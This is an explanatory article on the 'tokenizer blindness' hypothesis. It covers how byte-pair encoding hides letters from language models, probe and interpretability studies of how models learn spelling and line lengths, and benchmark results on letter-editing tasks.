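# Tokenizer blindness in large language models: the hypothesis and the evidence for it

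## What does a language model receive in place of letters, and what is said to follow?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next chunk, called a token. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single letter or a punctuation mark. The model handles each token as a number, which doesn't show the letters in the token. Tokenizer blindness is the hypothesis that this explains why models that could debug a program made mistakes such as miscounting the r's in "strawberry", writing couplets that didn't rhyme, and struggling with puzzles about the shapes of written characters.

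The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the input hides the letters, which is true of nearly all current systems. The second is that this causes the failures. Researchers disagree about the second claim because a model can learn things about a word that its input doesn't show.

### From text to numbers

Computers already store text as numbers. The Unicode standard gives each of roughly 150,000 characters a number, called its code point. The code point for "h" is 104, and the one for the Korean syllable 안 is a little over 50,000. UTF-8 writes each code point as one or more bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Chinese, Japanese or Korean character three, according to the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026). In UTF-8, "Hi!" becomes the bytes 72, 105 and 33.

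A few experimental models read those bytes directly, but length is an obstacle. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) point out in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* that an alphabet of only 256 symbols turns any text into a very long sequence, and that the transformer, the network design almost all LLMs share, can attend to only so many positions before the computation becomes impractical. Numbering every word also fails, because people keep coining words and no list is ever complete (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Anthropic's *Tokens*, a tutorial for users of its Claude models, compares the options on the sentence "The tokenizer rocks.", which becomes twenty tokens at one per character, four at one per word, and five with a compromise that splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer".

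Most developers reach that compromise through byte-pair encoding, or BPE. The recipe is short. Take a large sample of text as a string of bytes, find the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, replace that pair everywhere with a new symbol, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the size you want. Karpathy and Turgutlu run it on a corpus of eleven letters:

| Merge | Pair replaced | New symbol | Text afterwards | Length |
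|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | a a a b d a a a b a c | 11 |
| 1 | a a | Z | Z a b d Z a b a c | 9 |
| 2 | a b | Y | Z Y d Z Y a c | 7 |
| 3 | Z Y | X | X d X a c | 5 |

(At the second merge the pair "Za" is exactly as common as "ab", so a real implementation needs a rule for ties.)

X now stands for "aaab". A reader who has only the last line, X d X a c, sees one a, but the text contains seven, because each X includes three more. To count them all, the reader would need the record of merges.

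Karpathy and Turgutlu's practice tokenizer, trained on a blog post, first merged "e" with the space after it, and twenty merges cut the text from about 24,000 bytes to 19,000 tokens. Real tokenizers also start from the 256 byte values but make many thousands of merges. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens; GPT-4's tokenizer has 100,277 and GPT-5's has 200,019. Developers add some rules by hand, as when GPT-2's designers stopped letters from merging with punctuation so that "dog." and "dog!" wouldn't each take up a vocabulary entry. Otherwise, merges depend on how often adjacent tokens occur together, not on spelling or word structure. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, found "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" as a single entry in GPT-2's vocabulary, apparently the button labels of some website run together.

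Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often on different text, and then freeze it. The model receives text only as token IDs, which are the numbers of entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The IDs are arbitrary, so tokens 9906 and 9907 may have nothing else in common. The model uses each ID to look up a row in a large table. That row, called the embedding, holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. In Anthropic's illustration, "Hi" becomes token 13347, whose embedding starts 0.12, −0.48, 0.91.

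Training sets the values in the table. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar rows, so the row for "cat" is close to the row for "kitten". Later layers of the network adjust these numbers to fit the surrounding sentence. Nobody enters a token's spelling into the table, so if a row carries any information about letters, it was learned in training because it helped to predict text.

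There is some evidence that the rows don't combine the way spelling does. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared "assignment" with its parts "assign" and "ment" and found a cosine similarity of 0.21, where 1 means two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. For "import" and its parts "im" and "port", the similarity was 0.13. The finding is modest, because the meaning of "import" isn't the sum of "im" and "port" for people either, and letters could still be recoverable from rows that don't combine this way.

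### The r's in "strawberry"

Datta (2025), in *Why Models Can't Count 'r's in Strawberry*, ran the word "strawberry" through GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, which split it into "str" (ID 496), "aw" (675) and "berry" (15717). leerob gives the same split in *Tokenization*. These tokens contain one, zero and two r's, for a total of three. But GPT-4 receives the three IDs, which do not include 81, the ID for the letter r on its own.

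The word "strawberry" does not always split the same way. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw", "berry" as the typical division. In running text, however, a space comes before the word, and BPE usually includes that space in the token. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token, number 101830, for "strawberry" with its leading space.

| What the tokenizer receives | Tokens | r's in each token |
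|---|---|---|
| "strawberry", GPT-4 | str, aw, berry | 1, 0, 2 |
| "strawberry", another common split | st, raw, berry | 0, 1, 2 |
| " strawberry" with leading space, GPT-4o | one token | 3 |

The same word can reach a model as different numbers, depending on punctuation, position and capitalization. The developer Simon Willison notes that in GPT-2's vocabulary, "The" at the start of a sentence is token 464, while "the" after a space is 262. The number of tokens in a word can also differ between model families. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) counts nine tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok.

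Newer models still work this way. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) includes token counts from September 2026 for two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1. Both still include the space after a word in the next word's token, and the counts fit a rule that splits long numbers into groups of three digits.

Tokenization is a reversible code, so it preserves the letters, although Gwern calls the encoding "lossy". The documentation of *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer library, includes a one-line check that encodes "hello world", decodes the result and gets the same text back. Token 496 always stands for s, t, r. Datta's script recovered the count of three by decoding the tokens before counting.

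The script can decode tokens because it has the vocabulary list, which the model lacks. Decoding happens in ordinary software outside the model, while the model works on embeddings. The model has to learn the link between token 496 and its three letters as a fact, much like the capital of a country. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) introduces the term "token awareness" for this learned link and notes that a model may not have learned whether a given token contains any letters. One gap is enough to spoil a count, so a model that hasn't learned how many r's "str" contains goes wrong on "strawberry" at the first token.

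A model also writes in tokens, and it can write "r" as token 81. If it spells out a word with separators before answering, the letters are then in its context as separate tokens, and it can work on them directly.

### How a complaint became a hypothesis

In June 2020 Gwern had early access to GPT-3, a model 116 times the size of GPT-2, and used it to write poetry. It did better than GPT-2 at nearly everything, but its rhymes and puns improved much less. GPT-3 could discuss what a pun is and imitate the form of one, but the words it picked didn't sound alike. Gwern blamed BPE. Two words that look and sound similar may have no token in common, so a model has to memorise each rhyming pair separately. Gwern therefore predicted that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently and that larger models would do only slightly better.

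Gwern also tested how changes to the input affected GPT-3. The model solved anagrams noticeably better with a space between the letters, which gives every letter its own token. It failed at acrostic poems with normal text but succeeded once the prompt exposed the relevant letters. Matt Brockman, another early user, tested thousands of sums and found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved several-fold when the numbers had commas, which break them into chunks of at most three digits.

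Trials like these are stronger evidence than any list of errors because they hold the model fixed and vary only its input. But most were informal, and Gwern suggested another reason the commas might have helped. People who write out sums may use commas more often, which would have given the model more examples to learn from. Gwern also tried spaced letters and phonetic spellings for rhyme, but saw no improvement like the one for anagrams. If hidden spelling were the only obstacle, showing GPT-3 the sounds should have helped more.

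The idea reached a much wider audience through Andrej Karpathy, who released a two-hour lecture on tokenizers on 20 February 2024, the week after he left OpenAI. Willison (2024) singled out its closing section on the quirks of LLMs. The written version opens with a list of such quirks, including why LLMs can't spell, reverse a string or do simple arithmetic, and gives tokenization as the reason for each. The list ends by naming tokenization as the root of suffering, so it isn't entirely serious, but the body of the text repeats the claim about spelling, qualified only by "typically".

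Later that year, Chai and colleagues set out the complaint in an academic paper. Their "curse of tokenization" is that models are poor at judging length in characters or words, that a change of capitals changes the token IDs, and that models have "blindness to internal structure". They trace this blindness to the lookup table, which stores a separate row for each token and no record of how characters make up subwords and subwords make up words. For that last point they cite the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) uses the token account to define quantities that can be checked against errors, such as the number of tokens in a word and how many of its letters recur in more than one token. For example, GPT-4o reads "unbelievable" as "un", "bel", "ievable", so the word has twelve letters and three tokens, and b, e and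 l each appear in more than one token.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced the name "tokenizer blindness" in August 2025 in *TASE*, a benchmark of ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. They reported that the best model they tried scored far below people, and took this as support for the hypothesis. They write that reliance on subword tokenization leaves LLMs "deprived of direct access to complete character-level or visual information", and infer that the models are "fundamentally ill-equipped" for tasks that depend on structure or visual patterns. In their conclusion, they write of "confirming" the hypothesis.

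*See the Text* (2025) and *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) use a similar label, "character blindness", and Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) write of "sub-token blindness" in *SubTokenTest*. They say that models lack direct access to characters and must infer them from statistical patterns in the training text. This account is a little more careful than the one in TASE, because it leaves open that a model might infer the characters well.

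The hypothesis predicts the low score that Zhao and colleagues found, but that score doesn't confirm it, because a model that counts badly or has had no practice at such puzzles would also score low. Telling these explanations apart requires finding out which step the model failed at.

### Access, knowledge and use

Someone who hears the question "how many r's are there in strawberry?" doesn't see any letters either, but most people still answer correctly by recalling the spelling they have learned and counting the r's. A person or a model could fail to learn the spelling, recall it, or count correctly, and the term "blindness" doesn't distinguish between these failures.

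A language model has access to letters if its input presents them as separate units, which is not the case when an LLM reads normal text. The strict version of the hypothesis holds that a model without this access cannot do character-level work. If so, failures should persist across model sizes, training methods and prompts as long as the tokenizer stays the same, and they should disappear once each letter arrives as its own token or byte. A model that reliably answers letter questions about whole, unsplit words would refute the strict version.

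Such models exist, so the strict version is false. Barolo and Anthropic both describe the strawberry failure as past, even though the Claude models of September 2026 still read subword tokens. That example alone is weak evidence, since the question became so famous that its answer is all over the web. Chai and colleagues provide better evidence from a test that asked models to identify repeated letters in words (which letter occurs twice in "undertake"?), on which GPT-4 Turbo was close to perfect in 2024.

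A weaker version of the hypothesis remains tenable, in which lack of access to letters makes letter tasks harder and causes errors that a reader of letters wouldn't make. Testing it requires comparing how the same model handles the same word with and without spaces between the letters, or comparing two models with matching training, one on tokens and one on bytes. Gwern's anagrams are consistent with this version. Hou and colleagues say that byte-level models still struggle with such tasks, which would count against it.

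The knowledge explanation, which includes token awareness, concerns what the model has learned in training. If missing knowledge is the cause, a model that miscounts the letters of a word should also misspell it when asked to write it out. Errors should be more common on tokens whose spelling rarely appears in the training text, and extra spelling practice should reduce them. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, should find little trace of the letters. A model that spells a word correctly but miscounts its letters is evidence against this explanation, at least for that word.

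The remaining possibility is that the model has learned the spelling but doesn't use it when it answers. It would then typically get the direct question wrong but answer correctly when prompted to spell the word first. Examples in the prompt might help too, since they can show a model which of its abilities to use but can hardly teach it the spelling of new words. In the repeated-letter test of Chai and colleagues, the smaller Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, went from 0% correct with no examples to 81% with three, with the same tokenizer and weights. However, the scoring required an exact match, and a score of 0% suggests that many answers were in the wrong format, whether or not they were also wrong.

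An error that persists after a model has spelled out the word points to a failure to use the letters. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* reports such an error from its baseline, an ordinary model asked to count the r's in "Strawberry" step by step. The model correctly wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, then reported finding one R, and in the next line gave the total as two. The paper tentatively attributes the error to an interaction between BPE and faulty reasoning habits. But the model had plainly learned the spelling and had all the letters in its own output, so the split into "st", "raw" and "berry" no longer stood in the way. Either it ignored what it had just written and repeated a familiar wrong answer, or it can't reliably count three letters.

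## How does a model learn the spelling of tokens it never sees spelled out?

The model that wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then miscounted the r's had linked a few token IDs to ten letters. Nobody gives a model a list of spellings, so it must have learned the link from its training text.

### Clues in the training text

Some text spells words out, such as words spaced for emphasis ("t h e") and the word lists and spelling lessons on the web. In such text, the letters appear as separate tokens near the ordinary token for the word, so a model can learn the link as it learns any other association. But writers rarely spell words out, because readers can already see the letters.

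A less obvious clue is that the tokenizer doesn't always split a word the same way. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, collected examples from the tokenizer of the GPT models:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| " signature" (with leading space) | one token |
| "signature" | sign, ature |
| "SIGNATURE" | SIGN, ATURE |
| " signatre" (typo) | sign, atre |
| "Singnature" (typo) | Sing, nature |
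| " PlayStation" | one token |
| " Play-station" | Play, -, station |

Different token splits of the same word appear in similar sentences, and a model that treats them as unrelated will predict those sentences less well. The model could memorise each equivalence separately, but Kaushal and Mahowald argue that learning the letters is a more general solution, since it also covers splits the model has never seen. Typos help in the same way, because if "signatre" means "signature", then "atre" and "ature" must have something in common.

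The same word can be tokenized in many different ways in training text. Kaushal and Mahowald searched for 466 common long words in a sixth of the Pile, the text used to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They estimated that a word had 213 different tokenizations on average. Capitalization alone produced about six, and they attributed most of the rest to misspellings and variants.

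### Reading letters out of embeddings

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, measured how much information about spelling a model's embedding table contains. Their probe, SpellingBee, is a small text generator that takes only a token's embedding as input and writes the token's letters one at a time. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. The embeddings stayed frozen, so success on new tokens had to come from information already in them. As a control, they ran the same procedure with random numbers in place of the embeddings.

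SpellingBee spelled 31.8% of the test tokens perfectly from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words. The figure was 32.9% for GPT-2 Medium and 40.9% for AraBERT-Large, an Arabic model. SpellingBee spelled no tokens correctly when it was given random numbers instead of embeddings.

Part of this accuracy came from overlap between the training and test sets, because a probe trained on "dog" can more easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed from the training set every token that was too similar to a test token or shared its dictionary form, the share of tokens the probe could spell from their embeddings alone fell to about 17% for the two English models and 19.5% for the Arabic model.

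Kaushal and Mahowald tested an easier task. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained a classifier to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half the test tokens did, so guessing scores about 50. They reported F1 scores (which penalise both misses and false alarms, with 100 as perfect) of 93.7 for GPT-J, 84.3 for GPT-2, and 67.6 for GloVe, an older set of word embeddings made without a deep network.

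Those headline numbers are too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, noticed that the numbers match the scores for the letter z alone, although Kaushal and Mahowald present them as averages over 26 letters. Kaushal and Mahowald's breakdown for GPT-J supports the correction. They put the vowels u, a, o and e between 83 and 86 and name only five rare letters above 93, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 93.7.

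Sato and Sasano also found a confound. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one, so a probe that detects only token length will beat chance. They re-ran the test over the whole alphabet, with and without matching the lengths of the two groups:

| Model | Kaushal and Mahowald, reported F1 | Sato and Sasano, accuracy | The same, with lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
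| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

Even the lowest column is well above 50%, and GPT-J's 84% is a strong result for a model that never receives letters. It is still far short of being able to spell, because a probe that is wrong about one letter in six will often be wrong about some letter of a given token, and the probe doesn't test the order of the letters.

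### Which clues do the work?

To test whether variable splits help a model learn spelling, Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word embeddings on 1.1 billion characters of text and randomly changed how some words were split. For example, "schematics" could become "schema, tics" instead of the usual "sche, mat, ics". The probe's score rose from 63.2 with the standard tokenizer to 66.0 when 5% of words were split randomly. At 50% it fell to 62.3, probably because each token then appeared less often. The effect is small and comes from a toy method, not a transformer.

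Other results are evidence against word lists and spaced-out words as the main source of spelling knowledge. The probe detected 95.2% of first letters and 94.5% of second letters, whereas learning from alphabetical lists should make first letters much easier to detect. Rare tokens were, if anything, slightly easier than common ones, although models that learned mostly from text like "t h e" should know common tokens best.

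Sato and Sasano trained a GPT-2-sized model from scratch on about 13 billion tokens of web text. Its embeddings scored 66.7 on the length-matched probe. They then corrupted the training text in different ways to see how this affected the score.

In one version, Sato and Sasano replaced every letter with a random one, afresh each time, so that "she" might be "xwe" in one place and "dmj" in another. This removes all trace of English spelling, so the score should have dropped to 50, but it was 58.2. The remaining signal came from the tokenizer. If its rules merge t with h early, a token that ends in t will seldom come before a token that starts with h, because the two letters would usually have merged. A model that receives only IDs can still learn which IDs rarely follow which others, and that pattern depends on their letters. With a specially built tokenizer, the same random text gave a score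 of 62.4. When they also replaced the tokens with random ones of the same length, which destroys the pattern, the score fell to 50.1.

English spelling rules are a second clue to a token's spelling. Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer that cuts words every three letters, so "enterprise" becomes "ent, erp, ris, e". The probe was at chance for tokens at the start of a word. It scored 80.3 for later tokens, since the letters before them limit what can follow ("ck", for instance, rarely starts a word but often follows a short vowel). With ordinary BPE, tokens at the start of a word scored 75.3.

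Meaning and grammar also help. Kaushal and Mahowald report that about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do. A model that has learned from context that a token is an adverb can therefore make a good guess about whether it contains a y. Words starting with "sl" (slip, slide, slope) tend to have related meanings, which pulls their embeddings together. Sato and Sasano replaced each token's spelling with a fixed random string, which left grammar intact but removed the link between spelling and meaning. The score fell from 66.7 to 53.8.

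These statistical hints differ from knowing how a word is spelled. A model that links y to adverbs will be right about "quickly" and wrong about "often". The probe counts a good guess and a learned spelling alike, so the scores above overstate how much spelling knowledge a model could use to answer a question about a particular word. Sato and Sasano also caution that their model was small and that their text was all English and may have included explicit word lists.

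### Bigger models spell better

Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022), in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, tested models' spelling directly rather than through their embeddings. They gave each model a word and checked whether it wrote out the letters separated by spaces.

T5, a Google model that reads subword tokens, was worst at spelling the most common words. Even after spelling practice, its largest version, with 11 billion parameters, correctly spelled only 68% of the most common 1% of English words, compared with 90% of the rarest half. This is because 87% of the most common words are single tokens for T5, and practice on other words teaches it nothing about how those tokens are spelled. Rare words are split into pieces that also appear in the practice set.

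PaLM, a much larger Google model, was given only 20 examples in its prompt, so it must have learned to spell during ordinary training. Its 8-billion-parameter version spelled between 62% and 84% of English words correctly, depending on how common they were. The 62-billion version spelled at least 97%, and the 540-billion version at least 99%. Liu and colleagues call this "the spelling miracle" and say its source is unclear. The largest PaLM did worse outside English, spelling 89% of Arabic words and 63% of Thai ones.

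If spelling helps a model predict text, supplying it in advance might speed up training. Itzhak and Levy tried this by training an embedding table until a probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from it, then starting a RoBERTa model with that table. After 1,000 of roughly 16,000 training steps, the model's error on held-out text was within 0.01 of an ordinary model's. They suggest that models quickly learn the spelling they need for prediction. However, training could overwrite the supplied spellings, so a better method might still help. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding character structure to embeddings gave consistent gains across model sizes and standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

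### Where in the network the letters appear

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) traced information about a token's letters through the layers after the embedding in four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used single tokens of at least five lowercase letters and a prompt with three worked examples, such as "hello" followed by h e l l o.

Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens exactly, while Amber, the least accurate of the four models, spelled 58.9% exactly. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and were less accurate on later letters.

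Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes to predict each of a token's first five letters from its embedding alone. For Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the probes predicted the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time, but did steadily worse on later letters. So the models were writing letters that the probes couldn't predict from the embeddings.

Hiraoka and Inui next probed every layer, using the model's internal numbers just before it wrote each letter. In most of the models, accuracy rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and then jumped at what they call the "breakthrough" layer, about 45% of the way through Llama 3. In the last layers it was close to perfect. Attention lets a transformer draw on earlier positions in the text, and in three of the four models the breakthrough came at the layer that attended most strongly to the token being spelled. Switching off the 100 most influential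 neurons for the first or second letter did little harm to Llama 3, but switching off those for later letters did more.

Hiraoka and Inui's measurements are compatible with Kaushal and Mahowald's, even though Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings "do not know characters". Detecting that a token contains an e is easier than detecting that its fourth letter is an e. Hiraoka and Inui also left out the short tokens, whose spelling Sato and Sasano found easiest to recover.

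The near-perfect scores in the last layers should also be interpreted with care. Activations there largely encode the token the model is about to write, so the probe detects the answer rather than a store of spellings. Context also makes later letters easier to predict. By the fifth letter, the input includes the first four, and r is a reasonable guess after l, i, b, e.

If most spelling knowledge becomes available only while a model is spelling, the model may be unable to use it when a question demands an immediate answer. Hiraoka and Inui infer that success at spelling out tokens won't carry over to tasks such as spelling backwards or inserting letters, and that models must learn separately how to apply that knowledge. They didn't test those tasks.

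### Why the learning is slow

Cosma, Rușeti and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, offer a theory of why spelling takes so long to learn, along with an experiment that isolates the process. The theory uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Call the word W, its letters C, and the surrounding text X. Each word has one spelling, so

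I(W; C) = H(C),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the letters before you know the word. In other words, knowing the word settles the letters completely. Cosma and colleagues contrast this with I(X; C), the information that the surrounding text gives about the letters. They take this to be close to zero, because people don't write down what any reader can see. They compare spelling to common sense, which is also hard to learn from text because nobody bothers to state it.

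Tokenization is lossless, but recovering a token's spelling requires the vocabulary list. The high value of I(W; C) assumes access to that list, which the model has to reconstruct from text that rarely spells tokens out.

The formula doesn't quite express this, though. You can often infer a lot about the letters of a missing word from its context. For example, "a cup of hot black" makes "coffee" likely, and with it the letters c, o, f, f, e, e. Since words and spellings correspond one to one, I(X; C) equals I(X; W), which can't be near zero in any text that a language model can predict. The small quantity is the information that the text gives about which spelling belongs to which token ID. With that change the argument holds, although the clues that Sato and Sasano found mean that this information isn't zero.

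For the experiment, Cosma and colleagues designed 19 tasks, 7 on words and 12 on letters. None involves counting. Applied to "Strawberries are red and sweet.", some of them work like this:

| Task | Level | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the word "red" | word | Strawberries are and sweet. |
| Reverse the order of the words | word | sweet. and red are Strawberries |
| Remove the letter r | letter | Stawbeies ae ed and sweet. |
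| Reverse each word | letter | seirrebwartS era der dna .teews |
| Keep every third letter | letter | Saei eea e. |

Each training sentence consisted of sixteen "words" drawn at random from an invented vocabulary of 256 to 32,768 tokens, each a random string of 4, 6 or 8 letters, depending on the run. If a task altered a word, the result was no longer in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer split it into single letters. The training data therefore did contain evidence of how tokens are spelled, because it paired tokens with their letters, but only in fragments spread over many examples.

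Cosma and colleagues trained a small transformer (10 million parameters) for 750,000 steps. It learned the word tasks easily, but on the letter tasks it scored near zero for a long time and then improved abruptly. This jump came later with a larger vocabulary or longer tokens. With 8,192 tokens of four letters, the small model did not make the jump within the 750,000 steps, but a model with 45 million parameters made it after 180,000 steps and one with 150 million after 81,000. Adding a small module that shows the model each token's letters made the jump come early at every vocabulary size.

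Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring, which counts an answer only if every character is right. Reversing a sentence of sixteen four-letter words means writing 64 letters correctly. If errors were independent, a model with 90% accuracy per letter would get about one sentence in 850 right, and a model with 99% would get more than half, so steady improvement on letters would look like a sudden jump in the score. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge this but say that in earlier work, less strict measures changed sharply at the same point as exact match.

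They explain the jump with percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added at random. Picture the tokens on one side and the letters on the other, with a link for every "this token contains this letter" that the model has learned. At first there are isolated clumps. Past a threshold, most of them join up within a few more links. Lubana and colleagues had used this picture for concepts and their properties, and Cosma and colleagues apply it to tokens and letters. They predict that the number of training steps before the jump grows with

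√(|V| × K),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and K the number of letters per token. Going from 256 tokens to 32,768 should therefore delay the jump about elevenfold. When they divided the training steps by this quantity, the curves for different vocabulary sizes fell on top of each other. The larger models fit reasonably well too. Doubling the vocabulary from 8,192 to 16,384 should multiply the steps by 1.41, and for the 45-million and 150-million models it multiplied them by 1.44 and 1.36.

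A good fit to a square root supports the scaling rule, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation behind it, since other processes could give the same curve. The setting is also artificial. Random strings remove all the indirect clues in English, such as endings that go with adverbs, which makes learning harder than it is from real text. But every letter task exposes some letters, which real text seldom does, and this makes learning easier.

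When Cosma and colleagues switched to Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the plain 10-million-parameter model didn't learn the letters at all. They conclude that larger vocabularies make the problem worse, and point out that Google's Gemma 3 has around 256,000 tokens. The pattern is less clear among full-sized models. Of the four that Hiraoka and Inui tested, Amber had by far the smallest vocabulary (32,000 tokens) and spelled worst, while Llama 3, with a vocabulary of 128,256, spelled 94.4% of its tokens. The amount and kind of training evidently matter more than vocabulary size for models this large.

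### Counting characters to break a line

Text gives much clearer evidence of some facts about characters than it does of spelling. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and to predict where such a line ends, a model has to work out how many characters are already on it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks correctly with high probability.

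In one of their examples the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop it needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues traced the model's computation as follows:

1. The embedding of each token carries its length in characters.
2. In the first layer, several attention heads (units that each draw on particular earlier tokens) estimate the length of the line so far. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average of four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 97%.
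3. At each line break, a similar process gives the width of the line that just ended.
4. Other heads compare the current count with that width. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and their combined output gives the number of characters left.
5. Near the end of the network, the model combines the space left with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, it predicts a line break.

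The model represents the running count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. The twists keep 150 counts apart in less space than a straight line would need.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this count by changing it. When they overwrote those six dimensions with the average values for a different count, the model changed its decision about the line break. Deleting the dimensions substantially hurt its predictions only where the next token was a line break. They also created an equivalent of an optical illusion by inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks a place where a count may need to restart. With it inserted, some of the counting heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model stopped predicting the next break reliably. Most other character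 pairs they inserted had only a moderate effect.

Line wrapping is a character-level task that a model performs well without access to characters, because it has learned the length of each token and applies it. A token's length is much simpler than its spelling, since it is one number rather than a sequence of letters. Wrapped text also supplies feedback at the end of every line, so the skill doesn't require a large model. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found line-breaking among the 400 most prominent skills of a model with only 70 million parameters. Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated the line-wrapping test on open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia, and report in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* that size alone does not determine how well a model places its line breaks.

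## Which benchmarks are offered as evidence, and what did they find?

Models get constant practice at tracking line lengths from wrapped text, but very little text shows what happens to a word when you add a b after every e. Researchers therefore use questions about edits like that one to test whether tokens hide letters from models. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of such questions with known answers.

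### Spelling a word and editing it

In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) tested 13 open models with 7 billion to 132 billion parameters. They used the 1,000 most frequent English words of three or more letters, because tokenizers usually give frequent words a single token. Every prompt included four worked examples. Most of the letter tasks have a matching version that applies the same instruction to the words of a sentence. If a model can delete a word from a sentence but can't delete a letter from a word, it understands "delete" and its difficulty is with the letters.

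Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025), in *EXECUTE*, extended the benchmark to eight languages. They also reran the original English questions on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows their examples and that model's scores in percent:

| Task | On the letters of "there" | Score | On the words of "the sky is blue" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out | t h e r e | 99.8 | | |
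| Join up spaced letters | there | 98.4 | | |
| Contains | Is there a c? No | 67.1 | Is there a "the"? Yes | 86.8 |
| Insert | b after every e: thebreb | 4.2 | "is" after every "the": the is sky is blue | 62.0 |
| Delete | every e: thr | 56.6 | every "the": sky is blue | 83.7 |
| Substitute | a for e: thara | 34.4 | "is" for "the": is sky is blue | 90.4 |
| Swap | t and r: rhete | 6.1 | "the" and "is": is sky the blue | 63.7 |

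Llama spelled almost every word correctly but got only 4% of the letter insertions right. On the "contains" question, it did only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though a model that can spell out a word like "there" has all the information it needs to answer.

The 13 models tested on CUTE followed the same pattern. Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, had the widest gap, scoring 72.8 points higher at inserting words than at inserting letters. CUTE also includes a task without editing, in which the model picks which of two words is closer to a third, either in meaning or in spelling. Nearly all the models chose correctly by meaning 76–93% of the time, but all except Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models were near or below chance when choosing by spelling.

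Edman and colleagues conclude that most models seem to have information about how their tokens are spelled but fail to use it when they manipulate text. Hiraoka and Inui later predicted this pattern from their probes. A model can retrieve one letter at a time when it writes "t h e r e", but to write "thebreb" directly it has to choose its tokens without writing out the letters first.

Another explanation is that models favor real words, and "thebreb" isn't one. A check by Edman and colleagues bears on both explanations. They replaced the ordinary words with random strings of consonants such as "fxqg", which tokenizers break into small pieces, averaging 1.6 letters per token against 5.4 for the ordinary words. Models did as well or better on the random strings in every letter task but one, and the researchers take this as a sign that a model reading single characters would do best. But the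 random strings changed two things at once, exposing the letters and removing familiar words that might bias the answer. The one task that became harder shows that this bias exists, since a model told to join up "c q n r w" sometimes wrote "conquer".

Vocabulary size, which ranged from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, made no visible difference to results on CUTE. Larger models did better, but Edman and colleagues doubted that scale alone would fix insertion and swapping. They had no character-level model for comparison because nobody had yet trained one to follow instructions, though researchers have since run byte-level models on CUTE. Their strict scoring gave no credit to a model that spelled "hello" as H-E-L-L-O, so some scores are too low.

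### When models also mishandle words

Shin and Kaneko (2024), in *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, made a similar comparison with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 1.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B. They wrote 100 prompts per task from Wikipedia text and gave the same prompts to people, who scored 97 or more out of 100 on every letter task. These are GPT-4's scores, with 100 as perfect:

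| Task | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Find the words with a given letter, or the sentences with a given word | 59.5 | 92.6 |
| Insert at a given position | 36.8 | 62.5 |
| Delete | 27.7 | 57.8 |
| Replace | 55.8 | 99.1 |
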